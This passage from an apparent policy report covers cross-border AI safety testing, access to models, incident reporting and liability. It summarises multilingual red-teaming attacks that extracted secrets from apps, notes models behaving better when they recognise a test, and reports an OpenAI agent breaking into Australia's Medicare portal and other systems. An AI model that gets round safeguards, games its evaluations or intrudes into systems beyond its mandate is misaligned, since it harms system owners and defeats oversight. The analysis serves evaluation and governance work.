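| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Two unnamed agents for leaks and fraud; two unnamed models for hacking |
| Languages | English, plus one test in 14 languages | Ten | Nine for leaks and fraud |
| Tasks | School maths, reading, multilingual exam questions | Up to 699 prompts per language on crime, privacy, copying and attempts to defeat safeguards | 156 tasks per language on leaks and fraud; two public sets of hacking problems |
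| Who ran the tests | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore; Japan and Australia each repeated one language | Singapore for leaks and fraud; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |
| Main result | 95–96% correct in maths, after corrections | 85% and 74% of answers acceptable | 46% and 23% of leak and fraud tasks handled safely |

These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current ones perform. The institutes were mainly interested in method, and what they learned about it remains more useful than the scores.

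### Small choices, large differences

In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Llama 3.1 the same school maths problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples first, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight. The model scored 96.4 percent in the American test and 94.8 percent in the British one, but only 89.9 percent in the Singaporean one.

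The teams exchanged code and logs to find out why. They had allowed the model different amounts of text for its reasoning, and their programs extracted the final answer from that text in different ways. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent without any change to the model. A regulator with only the two certified scores could not have discovered that the testing methods caused the difference.

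The reading test produced a wider gap, and this time nobody had made a mistake. The British team gave the model basic instructions and scored it at 73.3 on a 100-point scale. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The American team told the model to reason step by step, spent more time improving the instructions and got 82.7. All three scores are defensible, but only the American one would meet a pass mark of 80. In a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack, basic instructions like the British ones could make the model look safer than it is.

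Three members varied other settings in the hacking part of the July 2025 exercise, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* summarises. One setting was temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Raising it made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. South Korea separately ran one of the leak and fraud agents at eleven temperatures, five times each, and found no significant difference in safety. So a laboratory cannot assume that a setting that made no difference to one model will make no difference to the next.

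Doubling the amount of text an agent could process per attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes, though the institutes warned that stronger models might benefit more from the higher limit. They also found that agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. The agents could still have solved these tasks another way, but the laboratories' faulty computers may have partly caused some of the recorded failures.

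### Who grades the answers

A program can check a maths answer by comparing it with the right number, but judging whether an answer about money laundering is acceptable is harder. Having people read thousands of answers is slow, so evaluators often use a second language model to grade them. The Network's members checked these model graders against human graders.

In the February 2025 exercise, the automated grader disagreed with human graders on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese, 15 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin. In English, Kiswahili, Malay and Cantonese, it disagreed on no more than 5 percent. The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one case, a user wanted to run a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations and explained what the test would need. The automated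 grader accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human grader rejected it because it seemed to endorse the plan.

Agents were harder to grade. Two automated graders disagreed with people on about 23 and 28 percent of tasks on average, and on up to 41 percent in the worst language. Kiswahili, which had presented few problems in February, was among the three worst. The two results don't contradict each other, because the graders and tasks were different, but they show that a grader checked on chatbot answers in a language still needs to be checked on agents in that language. The graders were mostly too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans, so a regulator comparing Mandarin with Telugu could mistake a difference in grading for a difference in safety.

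Human graders are not fully reliable either. Seah and colleagues report that graders disagreed about whether it was safe to send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. In the February exercise, some graders changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had few graders to check one another's work.

Some disagreements come from differences in national law. Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test malicious use then stopped making sense, because Canadian law differed. Kenya and Singapore could grade the same answer differently for equally good reasons. So a country that accepts foreign test results should ideally receive the answers as well as the score.

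Narrower questions seem to help. Singapore and South Korea later had an automated grader check specific facts, such as whether an agent had put a software access key into an email, instead of whether it had disclosed anything sensitive. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that people still disagreed with the grader 18 percent of the time on safety, but only 6 or 7 percent on whether the agent had done the job correctly.

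### What English-only testing misses

Llama 3.1 answered exam questions better in English than in any other language, and far better than in Swahili or Yoruba. The pattern is much less regular for safety. In the February 2025 tests, most languages were slightly behind English, by at most 10 to 15 percentage points. But on privacy, English was worse than several other languages, 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 for the other. The two models' results in Swahili differed by up to 31 points in a single category. In the July 2025 tests, English was slightly ahead overall, but only because of one of the two agents.

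Some of these differences are probably noise. With 156 tasks and one run per language, a pass rate near 40 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Translation adds more noise. In the July exercise, members had to translate the simulated tools an agent used as well as its instructions. If someone translated a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail, and the agent might look incompetent in that language because of a translation error.

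Even a perfect translation of an English test would miss harms that depend on local knowledge. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) used red-teaming to look for them. In November 2024 it brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries, and another 308 people took part online the following month. They tested four models, Claude 3.5, Llama, Aya and the Singaporean SEA-LION, for stereotypes in English and in regional languages such as Hindi, Thai and Vietnamese.

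Each country first drew up its own list of the biases that mattered most. India added caste, and South Korea added physical appearance. The participants posed as ordinary users, and 86 percent of the successful attempts at the in-person event needed only one prompt. Flattering questions worked especially well. A model that might refuse to name the ugliest people in South Korea could still say which province had the prettiest.

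IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that 69.4 percent of these successes were in regional languages and 30.6 percent in English. This split doesn't by itself show that the models did worse in regional languages, because it depends on how many attempts people made in each language, and IMDA concedes that participants' own language skills had some influence. Trained graders also rejected about two in five of the answers participants submitted as biased, so a count from one grading team might not match another's.

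The second challenge, in January 2026, gave a better comparison because IMDA calculated success rates per attempt. More than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract hidden information from seven simulated apps, set up in English and then in a regional language, or the other way round. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) sorts the attacks into four kinds.

| Kind of attack | Success in English | Average success in regional languages |
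|---|---|---|
| Disguising the purpose of a request through wording or language | 48% | 59% |
| Exploiting how a model splits text into tokens | 22% | 53% |
| Appealing to authority, politeness or local custom | 38% | 26% |
| Presenting the request as part of another task | 46% | 47% |

GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reported that the apps were far more secure in English, which is true for the second kind of attack, but the regional versions did better against the third and there was almost no difference on the fourth. The averages also hide large differences between languages. Vietnamese participants found a method that solved their easy challenges within 30 minutes, but it did not produce comparable results on the Malay version. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), a summary of first observations, reports that one participant needed 58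 techniques and more than an hour to get the secret out of an app in English, while the same app revealed it in Khmer in response to the first simple question.

The same prompt sometimes produced a leak on one attempt and a refusal on the next. A tester who tries an attack only once in each language could therefore get the comparison backwards by chance.

A Thai bank found a similar problem in a real product. The technology arm of Kasikornbank had built a chatbot to explain insurance and other benefits to the bank's staff, and put it through Singapore's testing scheme for AI applications. Testers tried Thai, Thai in Roman letters, English and a mixture. When they asked in Thai about the stock exchange, the chatbot named particular securities in a way that could be taken as investment advice. It was not designed to discuss investments, so a test limited to staff benefits would probably have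 missed this.

### One model, two laboratories

Singapore and South Korea have also produced the clearest example of two laboratories disagreeing about one model. For the results they published in January 2026, each country's institute built its own testing environment for the same 11 office and customer-service scenarios, such as handling a refund, and ran every scenario ten times with three unnamed models. A run counted as fully safe only if the agent met every applicable condition for handling sensitive data.

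With the strongest model, Model A, 47 of Singapore's 109 usable runs were not fully safe, a failure rate of 43 percent. South Korea counted 72 failures in 110 runs, or 65 percent. To see whether luck could explain a gap of 22 points, one can calculate its standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce. For failure rates p₁ and p₂ from n₁ and n₂ independent runs, it is

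√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

Here the standard error is 6.6 points. Chance rarely produces a gap of more than twice the standard error, about 13 points, and this gap is larger, so the two institutes were almost certainly measuring different things. If each had run every scenario only once, the standard error would have been 21 points, and chance could have explained the same gap.

The formula treats the runs as independent, but they are ten repeats of each of 11 scenarios. The formula is good enough for asking whether the institutes would disagree again on these scenarios, but not for predicting results on other tasks, where the effective sample size is 11. If the gap between the institutes varied across scenarios with a standard deviation of 40 points, the average gap would have a standard error of 12 points (40 divided by the square root of 11) and a 95 percent range of about −5 to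 49. Narrowing that range much would take more scenarios, because repeating the same 11 would add no new kinds of task.

The institutes attributed the gap to differences in their set-ups. For example, both used another language model to play the human user, but South Korea's agent had to decide when to consult this simulated user, while Singapore's software made the agent and the simulated user take turns, according to the project's final paper, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026).

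The way of counting matters almost as much. Most of the gap disappears when individual safety conditions are counted instead of perfect runs: Model A met 84 percent in Singapore and 79 percent in South Korea. But this measure can also mislead, because an agent that fails early, for example by not finding a customer's file, has no chance to leak it. In South Korea, the weakest model met 60 percent of its safety conditions, the same share as the second-best model, but it had failed so early in most tasks that 82 percent of the conditions never applied.

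Both institutes ranked the three models in the same order by how many of their runs were fully safe. Rankings may therefore be more consistent than scores from one institute to another, which is useful to a hospital choosing between two products. But a regulator usually needs a threshold. If the law required at least half of all runs to be fully safe, Model A would pass in Singapore and fail in South Korea.

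Baek and colleagues, who expanded the project to 12 tasks, deliberately kept the two environments different. This helps in finding faults, because a leak that appears in both is unlikely to be a quirk of one laboratory's software. It is the wrong design for verifying another laboratory's result. A Kenyan laboratory checking Singapore's result should use exactly the same settings, changing them if it wants to find what Singapore missed.

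### What the Network's guide settles

The Network's first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), is mainly for third-party evaluators and addresses many of the problems from the first exercise. Under the guide, evaluators should decide beforehand what they want to measure and score every model by the same criteria. They should adjust their instructions on one set of questions and report results from another, so that they do not tune the instructions to the questions they report on. They should also run each question several times, check automated graders against people on a sample, and report the uncertainty in the result.

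The guide also recommends keeping full logs and recording the exact model version, the settings and the name of the company that ran the model. The company matters because two cloud companies can offer nominally the same model with noticeably different abilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save money. If the laboratories in Kenya and Singapore used different cloud companies, this alone might explain their different scores. Even with the temperature at zero, answers can vary because of how the company processes requests in batches.

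Two laboratories can still follow the guide and get different scores. The guide allows evaluators to adapt their instructions to each model when measuring the most it can do, which is roughly how the American team got its higher reading score. It does not cover red-teaming, agents or how to interpret results, so a regulator cannot use it to decide how close two scores must be to count as the same, or which score is good enough. It also leaves open what an evaluator with little money should do first, which matters more for evaluators in Nairobi than for those in London.

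Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models have a firmer obligation, since the code requires their evaluations to be reproducible. But reproducing a test requires its questions, and evaluators keep some of them secret. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a paper in which Canada's institute argues for openness about methods but for withholding sensitive test material on weapons, cyberattacks and ways around safeguards. Other governments may then be unable to repeat some of the tests they care about most.

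The Network plans to cover agents in further guidance. Since July 2025, it does not appear to have published a fourth exercise for all its members, so the Singapore–Korea project is the best recent evidence on how much two institutes' results can differ when they test agents.

### When the model recognises the test

Frontier models now often recognise that someone is testing them, and may then behave better than they would with real users. There were early signs of this in the July 2025 exercise. One agent created a false identity as instructed, then added that people should use such simulations responsibly. In the English tests, Seah and colleagues found at least two such cases for one agent and five for the other.

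Some of the clues were obvious, such as email addresses ending in "example.com". In their later project, Singapore and South Korea used realistic addresses and hid the signs that the websites were running on a local computer, but Baek and colleagues still saw agents behave as though they were in a simulation. In its guide, the International Network asks evaluators to report when a model mentions being tested, and warns that a model may notice the test without mentioning it.

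Laboratories can agree on a test result that does not reflect how a model performs in use. Suppose Singapore and Kenya both find that the medication assistant gets 3 percent of doses wrong, using the same carefully documented questions. If the model answers more accurately when it detects a test, the true error rate on a busy ward might be 8 percent, and repeating the test in more laboratories would not reveal the difference. Finding it would require comparing the test results with records of what the assistant told real nurses, which belong to the hospital and its suppliers.

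## Will access and incident reports cross borders?

To learn how often an AI medication assistant gives a wrong dose on a real ward, a Kenyan evaluator would need the hospital's usage logs, which in this example are stored in Ireland. To learn why the errors happen, the evaluator would probably also need help from the developer in the United States. The company storing the logs and the developer can each refuse, and the American government can stop the developer from agreeing.

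### What a foreign evaluator may need

| Access to | What the evaluator can do with it | What may block it abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Test the product that users see | The developer does not offer the model there, or its terms forbid attacks |
| Unreleased model | Find faults before users meet them | The home government wants to test first |
| Internal records | Check whether the developer tested and monitored the model as it claims | Trade secrets and users' privacy |
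| Weights | Study the model from the inside and remove its safeguards | Fear of theft; export controls |
| Staff | Ask who knew about a fault and what they did | Confidentiality agreements; classified findings |

Governments can do a lot with the simplest kinds of access. In the International Network's first two joint exercises, the institutes tested Llama, Mistral and Gemma models whose weights anyone could download, so they didn't need permission. The exercises are therefore weak evidence about whether a government would let foreigners test a model it considers sensitive.

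Contracts can protect trade secrets fairly well, but security is harder. If a developer gave copies of its weights to ten national laboratories, thieves would have ten more places to steal them from. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even when both people are in San Francisco, so inviting the Kenyan evaluator to visit might not help. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May, before companies had to comply, but a year later it stopped foreigners from using two models at all.

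### Who got in early

The British institute has had the best access of any foreign body, as far as is publicly known. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 shortly before their release. OpenAI gave British testers more access in 2025, when they examined how well ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 resisted biological misuse. They received versions with fewer safeguards, unpublished details of how the safeguards worked, and the reasoning of the program that monitored for misuse. OpenAI says the testers sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, some of which led to fixes. They would probably have found fewer weaknesses with ordinary accounts.

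All of this rested on goodwill, which the US government could override. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on 9 June 2026. Four days later it announced it was closing access to them because the government, citing national security, required that no foreigner use them, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026).

The G7 leaders met in Évian that week. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reported from diplomatic sources that delegates had discussed an exemption for a limited number of "trusted partners", mainly with the US commerce secretary at the opening dinner. The partners could be countries or companies. The leaders also put the idea to the heads of AI companies, according to *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (Rose, 2026). Their joint statement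 promised closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, but the G7 cannot make the United States share anything.

The scheme would also do less for auditing than its name suggests. According to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, it would let G7 countries use the models to build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China. A French bank could then search its own software for flaws, but the scheme would not give a French evaluator the right to attack the model's safeguards and publish the result. Kenya's president was a guest at the summit, but none of these reports names Kenya, or any other country, as a likely partner.

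In September, the White House asked to test new models first, which kept Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute. This suggests that trusted status would not guarantee anyone early access. The institute had early access again by December 2026, when it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which includes results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

The EU has had less success despite stronger legal rights. In June it was still seeking access to Mythos to study the model's implications, and Rose, Rinke and Payne wrote that no European bank had been able to use Mythos. The AI Office can now demand access, but apparently only if the developer offers the model in the EU. A developer that keeps a model out of the EU, by choice or under orders from Washington, therefore also keeps it from the AI Office.

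There is less to report elsewhere. Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's AI Safety Institute in October 2025, but such a memorandum does not by itself give the institute access to models before their release.

### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and said newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

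The United States then briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. The agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and it too saw no immediate threat (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, 2026). The US government knew of the findings from the companies and British officials had a briefing, but a bank in Nairobi had only a press statement.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because criminals could use a published attack long before banks and hospitals had replaced the weak algorithms. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker privately for the same reason. But a widely used algorithm has no single maker who can repair it for everyone, and nearly every government depends on it.

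On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the newer standards. After the announcement, Kenyan officials could give their own banks the same advice, but they could not tell how urgent it was or which systems to replace first.

Britain's role is more encouraging. The British government learned more than the public did and vouched for the conclusion without revealing the method. Kenya has more reason to believe two governments than one, even if they are close allies. A similar arrangement could work for safety tests, though this one depended on the United States choosing to brief Britain.

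### Partial remedies

A developer that fears theft could let foreign evaluators use a model at a secure site, where they could run tests but not copy the weights. The evaluators may want to hide their questions so that the developer cannot train the model to answer them. Specialised hardware can in principle keep both sides' secrets. OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology, demonstrated this with Anthropic and the British institute, but they used GPT-2, a small model whose weights were already public. Doing the same with a frontier model that skilled thieves are trying to steal would be much harder. A secure site also doesn't help if the developer's government forbids the evaluators from visiting.

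Summaries are easier to share. A useful one would include the details that the International Network's guide asks for, and also list what the evaluators could see and what the developer had removed. But a developer can leave out the awkward parts. METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after reading examples that were missing from the public version of Anthropic's risk report. Someone outside the company, ideally chosen with the receiving country's help, therefore has to compare the summary with the full version.

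In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet recommends exploring secondments and technical placements with frontier developers. It also recommends encouraging developers to set up research and safety work in Australia, to give the government more leverage over them. An official who spends six months at a developer would learn how its safety teams work, but would probably have to sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing anything important.

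The Australian government also plans to make access compulsory. It wants a new regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. Penalties may persuade a reluctant developer. But if an American order forbade the access that Australian law required, an American developer would more likely stop selling the model in Australia than disobey its own government.

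### The Medicare breach, in order

Australia's plans followed a breach that it did not notice. At around 4 or 5 am on 19 June 2026 in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics portal, which the agency Services Australia runs. Medicare is the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

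OpenAI was using the agent internally, without its public models' usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing the Guardian, adds that the agent accessed three other systems.

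OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of the agents' training and evaluation runs. At 2.42 am on 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first noticed the email in a daily sweep the following afternoon, began to check it after the weekend, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. On 24 September, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's disclosure.

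News of the breach therefore took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI had not recorded the breach for up to 54 of those days, then knew about it for at least 29 without telling Australia. The news then took nine days to get from elsewhere in the Australian government to the prime minister's office. A reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident could have shortened only the second period. To shorten the first, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents well enough to catch the intrusion in June.

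OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. He said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). OpenAI promised to report such incidents immediately in future. The government's review called the timing and method of the disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government, because Australia had good procedures for malicious hacking but none designed to recognise a new kind of incident like this one.

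### Did any law require earlier notice?

Australian law probably did not require OpenAI to report its agent's intrusion, because the reporting duties mostly fall on the victim of an attack. The reporting part of the *Cyber Security Act 2024* covers ransomware. A business that pays a ransom must tell the government within 72 hours, as the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25* explains, but nobody demanded a ransom here. A separate law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks on their own systems, within 12 hours in the most serious cases. The Privacy Act requires organisations to report certain breaches of the personal information they hold, but OpenAI held none of the information on the portal, and its agent apparently reached nothing personal.

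Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, told an online event that AI companies calling for more regulation "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already", and that existing cybersecurity rules are directly relevant to what they do. Her warning is fair, but a duty to keep systems secure does not necessarily include a duty to warn a stranger whose system a company's AI agent has entered. The government's review recommended considering "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which it would have had less reason to do if a general duty to report already existed.

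California's SB 53 did not fill the gap, although OpenAI is based there. A developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, found the same gap after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and reported that state senator Scott Wiener called the gap a mistake.

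OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after that hack. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported the request on 24 August. By then, OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach but had not yet told Australia. Even a company that sincerely wants a better reporting law can report badly without one.

### Different triggers, deadlines and recipients

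The OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. It lists 29 criteria, such as what happened, how serious it was, who was harmed and what the AI system was doing. Only some of the criteria are mandatory, and countries can adapt the framework to their own laws. Governments can choose whether to adopt it, so it has no deadline of its own. The EU and Californian rules are binding, except for the EU's voluntary code.

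| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Harm linked to an AI system, or a hazard that could plausibly lead to harm | None | Whichever body adopts the format |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | Authority of the member state where it happened |
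| EU code for general-purpose models | Similar serious harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority |

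The high-risk row will matter only from December 2027.

If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August and both deadlines had applied, the code's five days for a cybersecurity breach would have ended on 17 August and California's 15 days on 27 August, both well before 10 September. But it is doubtful that such a small intrusion counts as serious under the code, and it clearly did not meet California's trigger for reporting. Even a report made on time would have gone to EU or California authorities. SB 53 does not mention passing reports to foreign governments, so the Australian government might still have learned nothing.

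A wider reporting trigger would catch more near misses but also produce more reports. An agent that tries to access a restricted system and gives up when blocked has done no harm, yet a hundred such attempts in a month might be the best available warning. A small regulator could not investigate a hundred reports in depth, so it could ask for full reports on actual intrusions and a monthly count of failed attempts.

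California may influence what other governments ask for. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists incident reporting among the main subjects of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the largest developers will have to satisfy all three. Ziosi argues in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance around the world. If developers build their reporting systems around a Californian form, a country that uses roughly the same form will find it easier to get copies of their incident reports.

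Australia plans to introduce legislation in 2027 to set its own rules. These would require companies to report breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reported that OpenAI would face no criminal penalties over the June breach, but that does not settle whether a company should compensate a foreign victim.

### What a shared format would need

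The OECD's criteria would provide much of the content of a shared report, but an urgent warning also needs a few more basic details. Some accounts of the Medicare breach date it to 18 June and others to 19 June because of the time difference. An official who received both could count two incidents, so each incident needs one reference number and a time in a common time zone. The report should state separately when the incident happened, when the developer found it and when the developer told each government. It should also identify the model, even if the developer uses it only internally, and list every country affected.

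Cybersecurity already has a method for reporting incidents before all the facts are known. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, many important companies must send an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. If the incident affects another member state, the authorities pass the warning on. OpenAI could likewise have sent Australia a two-sentence warning in August and the technical details afterwards.

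Financial regulators have dealt with the problem of one event requiring many different forms. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, published a common format for reporting cyberattacks and other disruptions at banks. Each authority can adopt all or part of the format and keep its own rules for when a report is required and how soon it is due. AI regulators could also share a format without first agreeing on which incidents count as serious.

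Companies will report more if their reports cannot easily be used against them. Australia restricts how its government may use what a company tells the National Cyber Security Coordinator about a cyberattack, and the review recommended exploring similar protection for reports of AI incidents and near misses. This protection should cover the report but not the conduct it describes, because otherwise a developer could escape any penalty for a serious failure by reporting it early.

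Aviation has the most developed system for investigating across borders. Under ICAO's rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation and notifies the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built and where its operator is based. Those countries may send representatives, who can see the evidence. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in 2019, Ethiopia led the investigation, American investigators took part because the aircraft was American-made, and French experts read the flight recorders. The Americans and the French later disagreed publicly with parts of Ethiopia's report. A similar rule for AI would have given Australia the right to lead the inquiry into the Medicare breach and see OpenAI's logs.

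American aviation also handles near misses well. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report them confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

But an airliner crash is obvious, whereas Australia took twelve weeks to learn that anyone had entered its portal. An AI version would have to give the first duty to report to the developer, which has the logs, and let the affected country lead once it knows. It would also have to require developers to look for incidents, since they could otherwise avoid reporting by not checking their logs. Governments have so far promised less. At Paris in November they agreed only that a cooperation mechanism for serious incidents was worth exploring.

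Governments could start by sharing telephone numbers for reporting AI incidents at any hour. Countries that have joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, including Australia and the United States, must already each keep a contact point open day and night for urgent requests from the others. A similar system for AI incidents would have got OpenAI's warning to an official at 2.42 am instead of leaving it in an inbox for a day and a half, though the warning would still have been four weeks late.

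## Who pays when an AI system causes harm in another country?

Incident reports may help governments limit the damage from an AI system, but injured people rely on liability law to recover costs such as hospital bills. Some lawyers think the threat of lawsuits could also do more than coordinated audits to make developers careful. Governments would not have to agree on test methods first, and a developer that expects to pay for any harm has a reason to look for dangers that auditors don't check for.

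### Liability as the main check on developers

The law professor Gabriel Weil makes the strongest case for this view in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). A developer profits from a risky model while other people bear most of the risk, so Weil proposes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts would then not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a new field. Developers would also have a reason to invent better safety measures, whereas a regulator can usually only require measures that already exist.

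The main objection is that some harms are too large for any company to pay for. If a release has a 0.2 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $2 billion. But a developer worth $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that to remove the risk.

Weil proposes awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In one example, an AI system tricks and pressures 100 people into joining a dangerous drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If a jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, each victim would receive another $20 million, for a total of $2 billion. Weil concedes that this works only if small accidents are likely to come first, and that American courts usually require malice or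 recklessness for such damages.

Punitive damages are also hard to enforce abroad. In 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to enforce the punitive part of a California judgment because damages in German civil law are meant to compensate victims, not to punish. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, especially the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts it is feasible.

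Other companies could cover what one developer cannot pay. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the remaining frontier developers split the excess in proportion to how risky each is, which would give them a reason to monitor each other. This would raise more money, but probably not $1 trillion, and a country could not easily use its own law to collect from developers abroad.

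Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the threat of lawsuits can discourage research that everyone else depends on, because a developer that investigates its own model may produce evidence for the people who will sue it. A developer facing a ruinous claim might also take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. In 2024 Ramakrishnan called tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, the best way to regulate AI. Now that dangerous capabilities are emerging, Ramakrishnan considers it inadequate on its own and wants compulsory outside checks too.

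Some harms may also be too hard to prove. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, calls it an "impossible burden" to prove negligence when only a few laboratories hold the evidence. The legal scholar Anat Lior disagrees in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Lior points out that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's software. Fault will probably be harder to infer in most other AI injuries.

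### A patient in Munich

Suppose the Singapore company also sells its medication assistant to patients as an app. In January 2027 a woman in Munich downloads a version released that month. She asks about a dose of 2,5 mg, written with the German decimal comma, and a fault in the American developer's model causes the assistant to tell her to take 25 mg. She spends three weeks in hospital and claims €100,000.

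She can sue both companies in Germany, because German procedural law lets a victim sue where the injury happened, even if the defendant is in Singapore or California. The app's terms may name a court in Singapore, but such clauses have little effect under European law when a consumer accepted them before the dispute.

The EU's Rome II Regulation determines which country's law governs a claim for compensation outside a contract. For defective products, the court applies the law of the country where the victim lives if the product was marketed there. Otherwise, it considers the country where the victim acquired the product, and then the country where the damage occurred. The Munich court would therefore apply German law. A defendant can insist on its own country's law if it could not reasonably have foreseen that the product, or one of the same type, would be sold in Germany. The Singapore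 company could hardly argue this about an app in German. The American developer might try, but it would probably fail if it sells similar models in Germany.

Rome II does not cover privacy or defamation claims, and it binds only the courts of EU countries other than Denmark. Courts elsewhere, such as those in Nairobi or San Francisco, follow different rules.

**What must the patient prove?** Germany's Bundestag passed a new product liability law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The law carries out the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under rules from 1985. The directive expressly includes software, whether installed or used through the cloud. The patient has to prove that the product was defective, that she was harmed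 and that the defect caused the harm. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

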